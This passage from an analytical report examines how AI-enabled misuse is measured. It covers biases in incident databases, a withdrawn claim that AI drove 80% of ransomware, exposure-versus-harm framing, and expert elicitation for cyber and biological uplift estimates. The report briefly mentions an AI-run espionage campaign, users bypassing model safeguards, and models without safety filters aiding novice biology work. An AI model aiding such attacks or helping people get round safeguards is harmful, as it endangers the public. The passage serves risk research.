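Language strongly affects which incidents get recorded. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it had 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted almost half of them, and the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times* had supplied the most reports. In AIAAIC's collection, 47% of incidents concerned the United States and 2.3% concerned India. Part of that gap may reflect where companies first released AI products, but Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language reports. This is a particular problem for estimates of uplift, because if AI lets gangs work in new languages, most of the new victims will be in places the databases cover poorly.

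Novelty also affects the rate, because newspapers prefer surprising or controversial events. The hundredth call to a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice is seldom news. The same preference encourages companies to announce "firsts" before checking them. The security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that the program was a research prototype, built by a doctoral student and his colleagues at New York University and never used in an attack. A record compiled in those two days would have wrongly listed it as a criminal first.

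Providers' counts depend on how hard they look for misuse, which may explain part of the rise in higher-risk accounts at Anthropic. A policy change can have an even larger effect. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's content moderation figures as one measure of incidents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI systems. They had to exclude one automated operation, in which OpenAI deleted shared links after dropping a feature, because it made up over 80% of the measures OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. Including it would have made abuse appear to surge and then collapse.

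Companies that publish more about their incidents can look worse than companies that publish little. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, can make vendors with mature disclosure programmes look worse in this way. Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, so its count would drop if that site closed. Successful safeguards rarely produce a record, so these counts cannot show which vendor's safeguards are better.

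A security company has a commercial reason to publicise attacks that its products stop, and an AI provider may gain a reputation for vigilance, or for having powerful models, by describing how criminals use them. Advania's *The rise of AI in cyber threats* warns of a growing number of weakly supported reports that serve to market security products. Advania sells IT services itself, but its complaint matches cases such as ESET's. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about incidents involving their own AI systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, in those filings.

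Underreporting by victims probably hides more fraud from incident data than any other bias. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys between 2005 and 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses. The surveys predate generative AI, and nobody knows whether victims of voice-cloning scams complain more often or less.

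Children face an additional obstacle because the person harmed is often not the account holder. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish case in which students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. The girls had never used the app, so its operator would have had no reason to hear from them.

Governments and companies keep some incidents secret. Governments may keep terrorism cases out of the public record for national security reasons. Banks have to disclose many data breaches but can usually deal with failed attacks privately. Successful attacks are therefore overrepresented in Verizon's yearly breach report, which draws on cases from investigators, insurers and police. Mengesha and colleagues calculated that 87% of the incidents it recorded at large financial organisations in one year, and 96%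 in the next, were successful breaches. An analyst who used 96% as the chance that an attack succeeds would greatly overestimate it. In the offenders' logs that Cisco Talos recovered, some automated attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### Rising attention against growing under-reporting

The biases would matter less if they stayed constant, but two of them are changing in opposite directions. Growing attention to AI leads journalists to look for it in stories where they would once have ignored it, which raises the reporting rate. But they also lose interest in each additional case as AI becomes ordinary, which lowers the rate.

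Trout and colleagues compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. Their incident index combined news-based incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combined users, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two data series. They conclude that AI is probably becoming more reliable per unit of use.

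However, they suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs rising attention in the AI Incident Database, one of their main sources. Any part of the fall they attribute to under-reporting can't be credited to safer systems. Under-reporting could explain the entire fall if the overall reporting rate had dropped to about a fifth of its former level. Removing one series at a time can't rule this out, because the reporting rate could have fallen in several series at once.

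Another of their comparisons suggests that missing reports explain at least some of the fall. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled in two years. OpenAI searches its own service for abuse, and its count of moderation measures and abuse reports grew 5.1-fold in one year, almost as fast as the 5.8-fold growth in ChatGPT messages. Some of the growth in OpenAI's count may come from better detection and duplicate complaints, so the true growth rate probably lies between the rates in the two records.

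Incident data probably overstates a striking new method of misuse for its first year or two, because the method attracts attention, and understates it once it is routine and many cases go unreported. An analyst who applies one reporting rate to everything will tend to overestimate new offences and underestimate established ones, which may be doing more damage.

### The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware

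A widely repeated statistic about AI and ransomware shows how inaccurate a count can be. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security, linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" threat actors. Elsewhere, the paper makes the stronger claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

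The team labelled eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups, without examining each attack for signs of AI. LockBit contributed 815 attacks and RansomHub 548. Under this method, if one member of LockBit had used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, all 815 attacks would have counted. For Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, the team cites a web page whose headline warns that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the attacks they counted took place in 2024.

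The denominator has a problem too. 2,811 is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in a later table, which Siegel and colleagues present as the top ten "AI associated" ransomware groups. The 2,272 attacks are those by eight of the ten, excluding Play and Medusa. The 80% therefore appears to be a share of the attacks by ten selected groups, with attacks by all other groups left out. If the team had applied the later table's label consistently, the share would have been 100%.

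Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* describes criticism of a paper on the subject. Critics objected that the paper included malware that had been inactive for years, and they could not tell how the team had established that AI was involved. Advania adds that several groups on the paper's list had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, though both spread in 2017. Its evidence that the Maze ransomware used AI is that Maze kept changing its code to avoid detection, which malware could do long before generative AI.

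Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised Anthropic's first report on GTG-1002, called the findings almost complete nonsense, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the method. Beaumont also pointed to a financial motive, writing that Safe Security paid MIT Sloan and that the principal researcher sat on the company's board, while the paper recommended the kind of AI-based defence that Safe Security sells. None of this would make the figure wrong if the method were sound, but it is a reason to check the method.

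MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, but the number had already spread. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, had told readers of a security news site that AI powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Anyone who collects news reports for a database may still find such articles, which do not mention the withdrawal. Grading each attack separately, as Miessler grades every entry in his ledger, would have prevented the main error, which was treating a group's reputation as evidence about a particular attack.

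### Separating exposure from harm

The identity suggests estimating exposure and harm separately before comparing them. Mengesha and colleagues begin by writing a precise question in a format they call SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For invoice fraud, an analyst might ask, "Among small Dutch firms that receive a false bill written with AI, how many pay it per calendar year?" The firms that receive such a bill are the exposure, and the payments are the harm.

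The analyst then estimates both quantities in two periods. Direct measurement is best, followed by a combination of partial sources and then by expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The incident databases supply only a lower bound on actual harm. Finally, the analyst uses the changes in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure to place the question in one of four trajectories.

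| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | *Escalating*: urgent attention | *Concentrating*: protection for the people still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | *Mitigating*: continued monitoring | *Receding*: perhaps no new measures |

The invented example with 300 million users belongs under *mitigating*, even though it has 100 more victims than the year before. The labels describe the direction of change, not the size of the harm, so a *receding* harm can still be large.

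The format works well when both quantities are available, as they are for driverless cars. US rules require companies to report crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. When they repeated the calculation with random errors in the estimates, they gave *mitigating* a weight of 91%.

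Misuse was much harder to classify. The team tried to classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms and found that recorded breaches of those firms had fallen from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector had risen from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in who supplies data to Verizon. Nobody had counted the attacks themselves, so the team left the question unclassified.

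Complaints of investment fraud of all kinds, with or without deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), rose by about half in a year, from 48,000 to 73,000. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed. If the analyst treats all of them as exposed, reported harm per person rose by half. But if scammers made twice as many approaches as the year before, reported harm per approach fell by a quarter. Both calculations can be right, since they answer different questions. A four-factor estimate needs the second, but offenders don't disclose how many approaches they make.

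### Trends, ranges and overlapping records

Analysts can sometimes avoid estimating the reporting rate by comparing two periods. If a database records 5% of cases in both years, the ratio of the two counts is correct, even though both counts are 20 times too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute levels.

The method fails if the reporting rate changes. In the invented example, reports per million users double from 0.1 to 0.2. An analyst who assumed a constant reporting rate would call the trend *escalating* when it is *mitigating*. The assumption becomes less safe as an offence attracts more attention, so trends are least reliable for the new forms of misuse that interest threat modellers most.

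A more cautious analyst can assume a range for the reporting rate and check which conclusions hold across it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such bounds, following the economist Charles Manski. Suppose the rate was between 5% and 20% in each year. The ten reports in the first year then imply 0.5 to 2 harms per million users, and the 60 reports in the second imply 1 to 4. Harm per user may have changed by anything from a halving to an eightfold rise. Realistic ranges are often this wide, but they at least show that a better estimate of the reporting rate would be more useful than another year of reports.

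Analysts can use the overlap between databases to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them, a method epidemiologists call capture–recapture. Suppose one database has 200 invoice frauds, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 150 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all cases, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500, of which the two databases list only 290.

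The calculation assumes that the databases find cases independently, but the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news stories. A case in one is then more likely to appear in the other, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The method also cannot count cases that had no chance of appearing in either database. If 5,000 frauds took place and only 500 reached a newspaper, even a perfect calculation would give 500. Analysts also have to recognise duplicates before they can measure the overlap, as Allmendinger and colleagues did when they merged matching records from three databases to arrive at 9,001 incidents.

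### Victim surveys

A survey avoids several filters by asking a random sample of people what has happened to them, whether or not they complained, so it is the best check on the reporting rate for common offences such as consumer fraud. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend surveys for sexual deepfakes, which have become too common for a list of individual incidents to capture.

Surveys cannot solve the attribution problem, because people can report only the AI use they noticed. They also work poorly for rare harms. If one adult in 1,000 suffers a particular fraud each year, a survey of 5,000 adults would find about five victims on average, but chance alone could easily produce anything from two to nine. An apparent doubling from one year to the next would therefore be very weak evidence of a real increase. Victims of espionage or influence campaigns often do not know they are victims, so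 a survey of any size would miss many of them.

### What reporting laws leave out

Mandatory reporting could improve disclosure, the filter where companies' incentives matter most. Mengesha and colleagues found three laws that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

| Law | Who has to report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Many harms that most people would call serious, and organisations that only deploy a general-purpose model |
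| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Everything except catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | The same as SB 53 |

The Californian and New York laws would not cover a gang that stole $20,000 with chatbot-written invoices, because the loss is far from catastrophic. They would also exclude almost all the fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery in the public databases for the same reason. The laws may eventually provide evidence about rare, severe misuse, for which there are few cases, but very little about the offences that people already commit in large numbers.

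None of the three laws gives outside analysts access to the reports. Under the EU's rules, reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, depending on the type of system, and no one is required to combine or publish them. Officials may therefore learn the reporting rate for some harms while the public databases still depend on newspapers. Even yearly totals by type of offence, published without company names, would let researchers compare the official reports with the public databases.

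Insurers could supply another record, since a company that hides a fraud from the press may still claim for the loss. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database where insurers would pool this information, and a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on the one American aviation uses for near misses. Claims would show the size of losses far better than news stories do, but they would cover only insured victims and so leave out most of the individuals whom fraudsters target.

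Laws that require developers to report incidents also reveal little about misuse of open-weight models, because the developers cannot see how offenders use them. Evidence of that use has to come from victims, police investigations or the offender's own computer.

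## How expert elicitation produces estimates

Incident records rarely show how many offenders there are, how often they try or how many fail, so threat modellers who need those numbers ask specialists to estimate them. In expert elicitation, a facilitator puts the same precisely worded questions to every member of a panel, collects numbers with written reasons, and combines the answers by a stated rule. This helps counter people's tendency in ordinary meetings to defer to the most senior person or drift towards the first figure mentioned.

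### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, including the unusual ones, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior analyst to contradict a famous one.

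Expert elicitation is slow and can be expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study usually takes three to four months, and the specialists may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. When American regulators assessed the risk of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

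*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew that field spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them. On average, they gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

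The 21% is hard to interpret because "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights or democracy. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates, so one expert could have reached the financial threshold by attributing a share of ordinary cybercrime to AI while another was imagining a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different routes to the threshold in mind. The study is a useful record of what specialists worry about, but a threat model needs an estimate for one kind of actor, method and harm.

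### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another. Suppose a panel has to estimate how many of every 100 small firms that receive a false bill written with a chatbot will pay it.

First, the experts study the evidence and each give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Setting the range before stating confidence in it helps people avoid ranges that are too narrow. The figures below are invented.

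| Expert | Lowest, best guess, highest | Confidence | Best guess after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 3%, 6% | 80% | 3% |
| B | 2%, 4%, 10% | 70% | 4% |
| C | 20%, 30%, 50% | 90% | 5% |
| D | 0.5%, 2%, 5% | 60% | 2% |

In the discussion, C learns that the others estimated payments among all firms that receive a bill, whereas C had considered only firms where the clerk already believed the bill. C's revised answer lowers the average from 9.75% to 3.5%. The facilitator does not press for agreement, because if D still thinks 2% is right, the final estimate should reflect that doubt. The last step therefore combines the answers mathematically.

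*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop in which SaferAI tried the protocol. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. They judged the model's ability by the hardest task it could solve on the hacking benchmark Cybench. For each of five tasks, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

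Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance without AI at 25%. The experts thought that the language models of early 2025 raised it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve everything on Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Seven people answered every question. The team discarded two experts' answers after later conversations confirmed that those experts had misread the question, as C did in the example.

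The team divided the experts into two groups and gave both the same material. Lorenz and Fritz found that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. This gap is larger than the effect the experts were trying to estimate, since they thought current AI helped the criminals by 5 to 10 points.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

SaferAI's cyber models, published in December 2025, apply the same protocol to whole attacks. Murray and colleagues selected nine scenarios that were realistic, distinct from one another and, where possible, common in the past. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This saved work, but it means that finding uplift in most of the nine does not show that AI helps with most cyberattacks.

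In each model, the team divided the chance of success, one of the four factors, into steps taken from ATT&CK. They kept only the steps where failure would stop the attack. The experts estimated the chance of succeeding at each step, assuming the previous one had succeeded.

The team drew on police and government figures, security companies' reports and news coverage for the baseline. A specialist then reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes. Murray and colleagues point out that reviewers may stay too close to a finished figure they are shown. Asking several experts to build separate baselines would avoid this but cost more.

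To estimate uplift, the team measured AI capability by the tasks a system could solve in Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The experts imagined attackers with an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and estimated how each factor would change. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after an online workshop. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

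These nine people judged only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

#### From ranges to a total

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would give the wrong total, because people usually offer the value they think most likely, which can be well below the average. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the team used a distribution whose average is

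(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an expert thinks a gang will probably make 100 attempts a year, but possibly as few as 50 or as many as 400, the weighted average is (50 + 4 × 100 + 400) ÷ 6, or about 142.

In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's ranges. This preserves the links between each expert's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 210 gangs to make 60 attempts each, and another expects 400 gangs to make 200 each. Their totals are 12,600 and 80,000 attempts, which average 46,300. If half the runs instead combined one expert's number of gangs with the other's number of attempts per gang, the average would fall to 39,650, and the two extreme totals would appear half as often.

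#### What the models showed

Amateur phishing had the largest proportional rise of the seven scenarios in which the models showed uplift. The simulated specialists attributed this to AI's ability to write personalized messages and gather information about the recipients.

Risk fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated specialists reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of how they changed the ranges. Some baseline ranges extended much further above the most likely value than below it, and the simulated specialists replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the example above, changing the range from 50–400 to 80–120 would lower the average from 142 to 100 attempts, although the most likely value would stay at 100. Estimated harm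 would drop by 30% even though no one had concluded that attackers would do worse.

The human experts disagreed most about how many groups would attack, how often, and how much damage they would cause. These estimates spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. Estimates of probabilities varied less, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Incident records are weakest on the numbers of actors and attempts, so modellers have to rely most on experts for these numbers, which are among the estimates the experts disagreed about most.

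Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers or treating them as forecasts. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack defenders should work on first. But eight of the nine scenarios depend on one language model's estimates, which could also distort the comparisons. Another drawback is that if losses turn out very different from the estimates, nobody can count that as a failed forecast.

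### Language models in place of a panel

SaferAI compared the simulated specialists with human specialists in the ransomware scenario. The simulated specialists' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was also far larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same pattern held for the other eight risk models, they would understate the uplift.

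Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had five simulated experts predict it from the other agents' scores. Two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when using the mean of the remaining scores. When they also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, which indicates that the models had been using relevant knowledge.

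The simulated experts predicted scores better than they estimated their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting benchmark scores is also easier than the task threat modellers have in mind, because the scores follow a fairly regular pattern that a model can extrapolate, whereas nobody publishes counts of the criminal groups that attempt ransomware with each AI system.

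When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated panels, the estimates of ransom payments were oddly low. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Once the wording was clearer, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The researchers could repeat the exercise immediately, which would have been impractical with a human panel. But human estimates had alerted them to the problem, and SaferAI had none for its other eight scenarios.

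Giving one model several personas adds little variety to its estimates. In the first round, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 between two models given the same persona. After the simulated experts read a summary of one another's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. SaferAI's five specialists, all played by one model, are therefore closer to one adviser than to five. A modeller who wants a realistic range should use several models and record how far apart their estimates were before any discussion.

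### Forecasts of biological risk

Most estimates of misuse can't be checked against a correct answer, but biology offers two partial tests. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median specialist put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

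Most of the panel expected AI to reach that level after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. By the specialists' own reasoning, the higher risk figure already applied when the study appeared.

Elicitation let the specialists compare policies for a situation that incident records cannot cover because it has never occurred, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the yearly risk of an epidemic in that situation at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

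The second test concerned how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They randomly gave half the participants access to the internet alone and the other half access to the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, before the results were in, what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

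| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts of the remaining 30 participants, who were biosecurity experts, fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, possibly because they underestimated how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about the groups because the differences between them were not statistically significant.

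The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, and there were four. They may have been less wrong about the relative effect. Because so few people succeeded, the trial is compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6, a range that includes the rough doubling implied by the median predictions. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

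The 2025 panel expected AI to take longer to do well on a test than it did, while the later one overestimated how much such AI would help a beginner in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Forecasters have difficulty predicting real-world results from test scores. SaferAI's experts also had to do this when they used Cybench scores to make estimates about ransomware attacks. The gap between test scores and real-world results may be smaller for ransomware, since most of an attack takes place on computers.

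After learning the result, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The 0.2% estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as misuse.

### The London ranking of AI crimes

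In February 2019, 31 delegates, mostly from the UK, attended a workshop at University College London. They came from universities, companies, the police, defence and government. The university announced the outcome in *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), which describes 20 ways AI could assist crime over the next 15 years.

Small groups of delegates rated each crime on four scales: harm to victims, profit to the criminal, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. They placed sticky notes on a grid with one space at each end and four in the middle, so they had to decide which crimes really stood out. The organisers then calculated an overall score, which the published ranking, *AI-enabled future crime*, gives as

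min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how harmful it would be. Taking the smaller of the two means that a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and seriously harmful.

Fake audio and video ranked first, and the delegates' examples included a criminal posing as the son or daughter of elderly parents to get money from them. Such voice-cloning scams are now routine. Tailored phishing was also in the top group, and SaferAI later estimated the largest uplift for this type of attack. The top group also included driverless vehicles as terrorist weapons, which have not become an established form of crime, although the 15 years are only about half over.

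The delegates put cyberattacks by systems that learn in the middle group because they were unsure whether criminals could carry them out. Miessler's ledger now includes attacks that AI ran on its own. The 20 crimes did not include making sexual images without the victim's consent, one of the best-documented misuses of AI.

The omission fits how the delegates thought about scale. They tended to rate crimes against single victims lower, and placed AI-assisted stalking near the bottom because they saw little scope for one offender to stalk many people. A sexual deepfake also usually targets one person, but sexual deepfakes became widespread because simple apps let a great many people, including schoolchildren, make them. In the four-factor estimate, this growth came from the number of actors, while the delegates had considered the number of victims per criminal.

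The ranking is hard to assess as a forecast because it contains no dates, numbers or probabilities. Fake videos could deserve first place whether they caused a thousand frauds or a million. Current events also influenced the delegates. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, which strengthened the view that AI-written fake news was achievable.

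### Four kinds of error

The remedies for *overconfidence* are the best developed. A facilitator can include questions whose answers will soon be available and check how often each expert's range contains the truth. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions. Murray and colleagues had no true answers for their cyber models, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check measures only whether experts allow for disagreement, since the group could be wrong and the outlier right.

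*Shared assumptions* are harder to detect because they produce agreement. Suppose nine experts each miss by about 9 percentage points in random directions. Averaging their answers reduces the error to about 3 points (9 ÷ √9). If all nine also share a belief that makes their answers 9 points too high, the average will still be about 9 points too high, and adding more experts who share the belief won't correct it. A shared belief that AI was years away from matching virologists skewed the 2025 biology panel's average.

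Giving experts the same figures can lead them to share an assumption. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert opinion and rates for comparable events. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a pathogen and also helped them plan an attack. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had made their estimates before seeing the author's.

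The choice of panel affects the estimate. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through channels where they could count replies, and 163 took part. People who are worried about AI may be more likely to accept. Of the final panel, 79% came from Europe or North America. Long-range forecasting studies have also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. These studies do not establish which group is right about rare disasters, but a panel that included both would at least reveal the difference. SaferAI had superforecasters lead the discussion among its specialists but took its estimates only from the specialists.

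Adjusting ranges or weights cannot correct for scenarios nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot model an entirely new kind of attack. If nobody has ever attempted an offence, its baseline is zero and multiplying it still gives zero, so the modeller has to estimate the absolute number of attempts without a starting point. Existing categories can also fail to capture what is new about an attack, as ATT&CK's did with the automatic linking of techniques in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A panel that estimated the campaign one ATT&CK step at a time could have judged every step correctly and still missed how many more attacks the same group could now attempt. Modellers can reduce this risk by asking the panel to propose its own scenarios before showing it a list, and by adding a scenario whenever a recorded case fits none of the existing ones.

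## Should incident data replace expert judgement?

Forecasters who predicted that 27% of beginners with AI would complete three laboratory tasks overestimated the result about fivefold. After a miss like that, it is tempting to leave experts out and build threat models from recorded cases alone. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Incident records show how offenders really work.
2. The distortions in those records are small, or analysts know them well enough to correct them.
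3. Future misuse will resemble past misuse.
4. Expert judgement is less reliable than the record.

If all four are true, threat models should be based on incidents. Few specialists defend the whole argument, but parts of it are common in debates about AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The same objection would apply to most estimates of AI-assisted biological attacks.

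### How offenders really work

Offenders have limited money, skill and patience, and recorded cases show what they chose to do within those limits. People who imagine risks tend to emphasise other things. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 events in the AI Incident Database with two lists of imagined risks. One contained 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 published frameworks. The other contained 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

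| Type of risk | Share of recorded harms | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the recorded harms, but an analyst who took scenarios only from model cards would barely consider them. This is a good reason to consult incident data when choosing scenarios. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) offers some further support. It classified 133 incidents and concluded that academic research often focuses too heavily on adversarial attacks, in which someone tricks or corrupts an AI system.

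The comparison does not show that experts underestimate how common fraud is. Nobody asked the researchers or developers how often anything happens. A framework usually lists a risk once, however common it is, so the 17% is a share of topics. A developer who posts a speech-recognition model has good reason to warn users about its errors but little reason to mention scams. Many developers also copy their warnings from other model cards, and Rao and colleagues counted the copies.

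The five-point gap between the incidents and the researchers' list may be partly due to labelling. Human coders sorted the researchers' risks into categories, but a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried the language model on the researchers' list, it put 32 risks under malicious use that the human coders had put elsewhere, about 3% of the list. If it added incidents to malicious use at the same rate, and did not miss as many malicious cases as it added, labelling could explain more than half of the gap.

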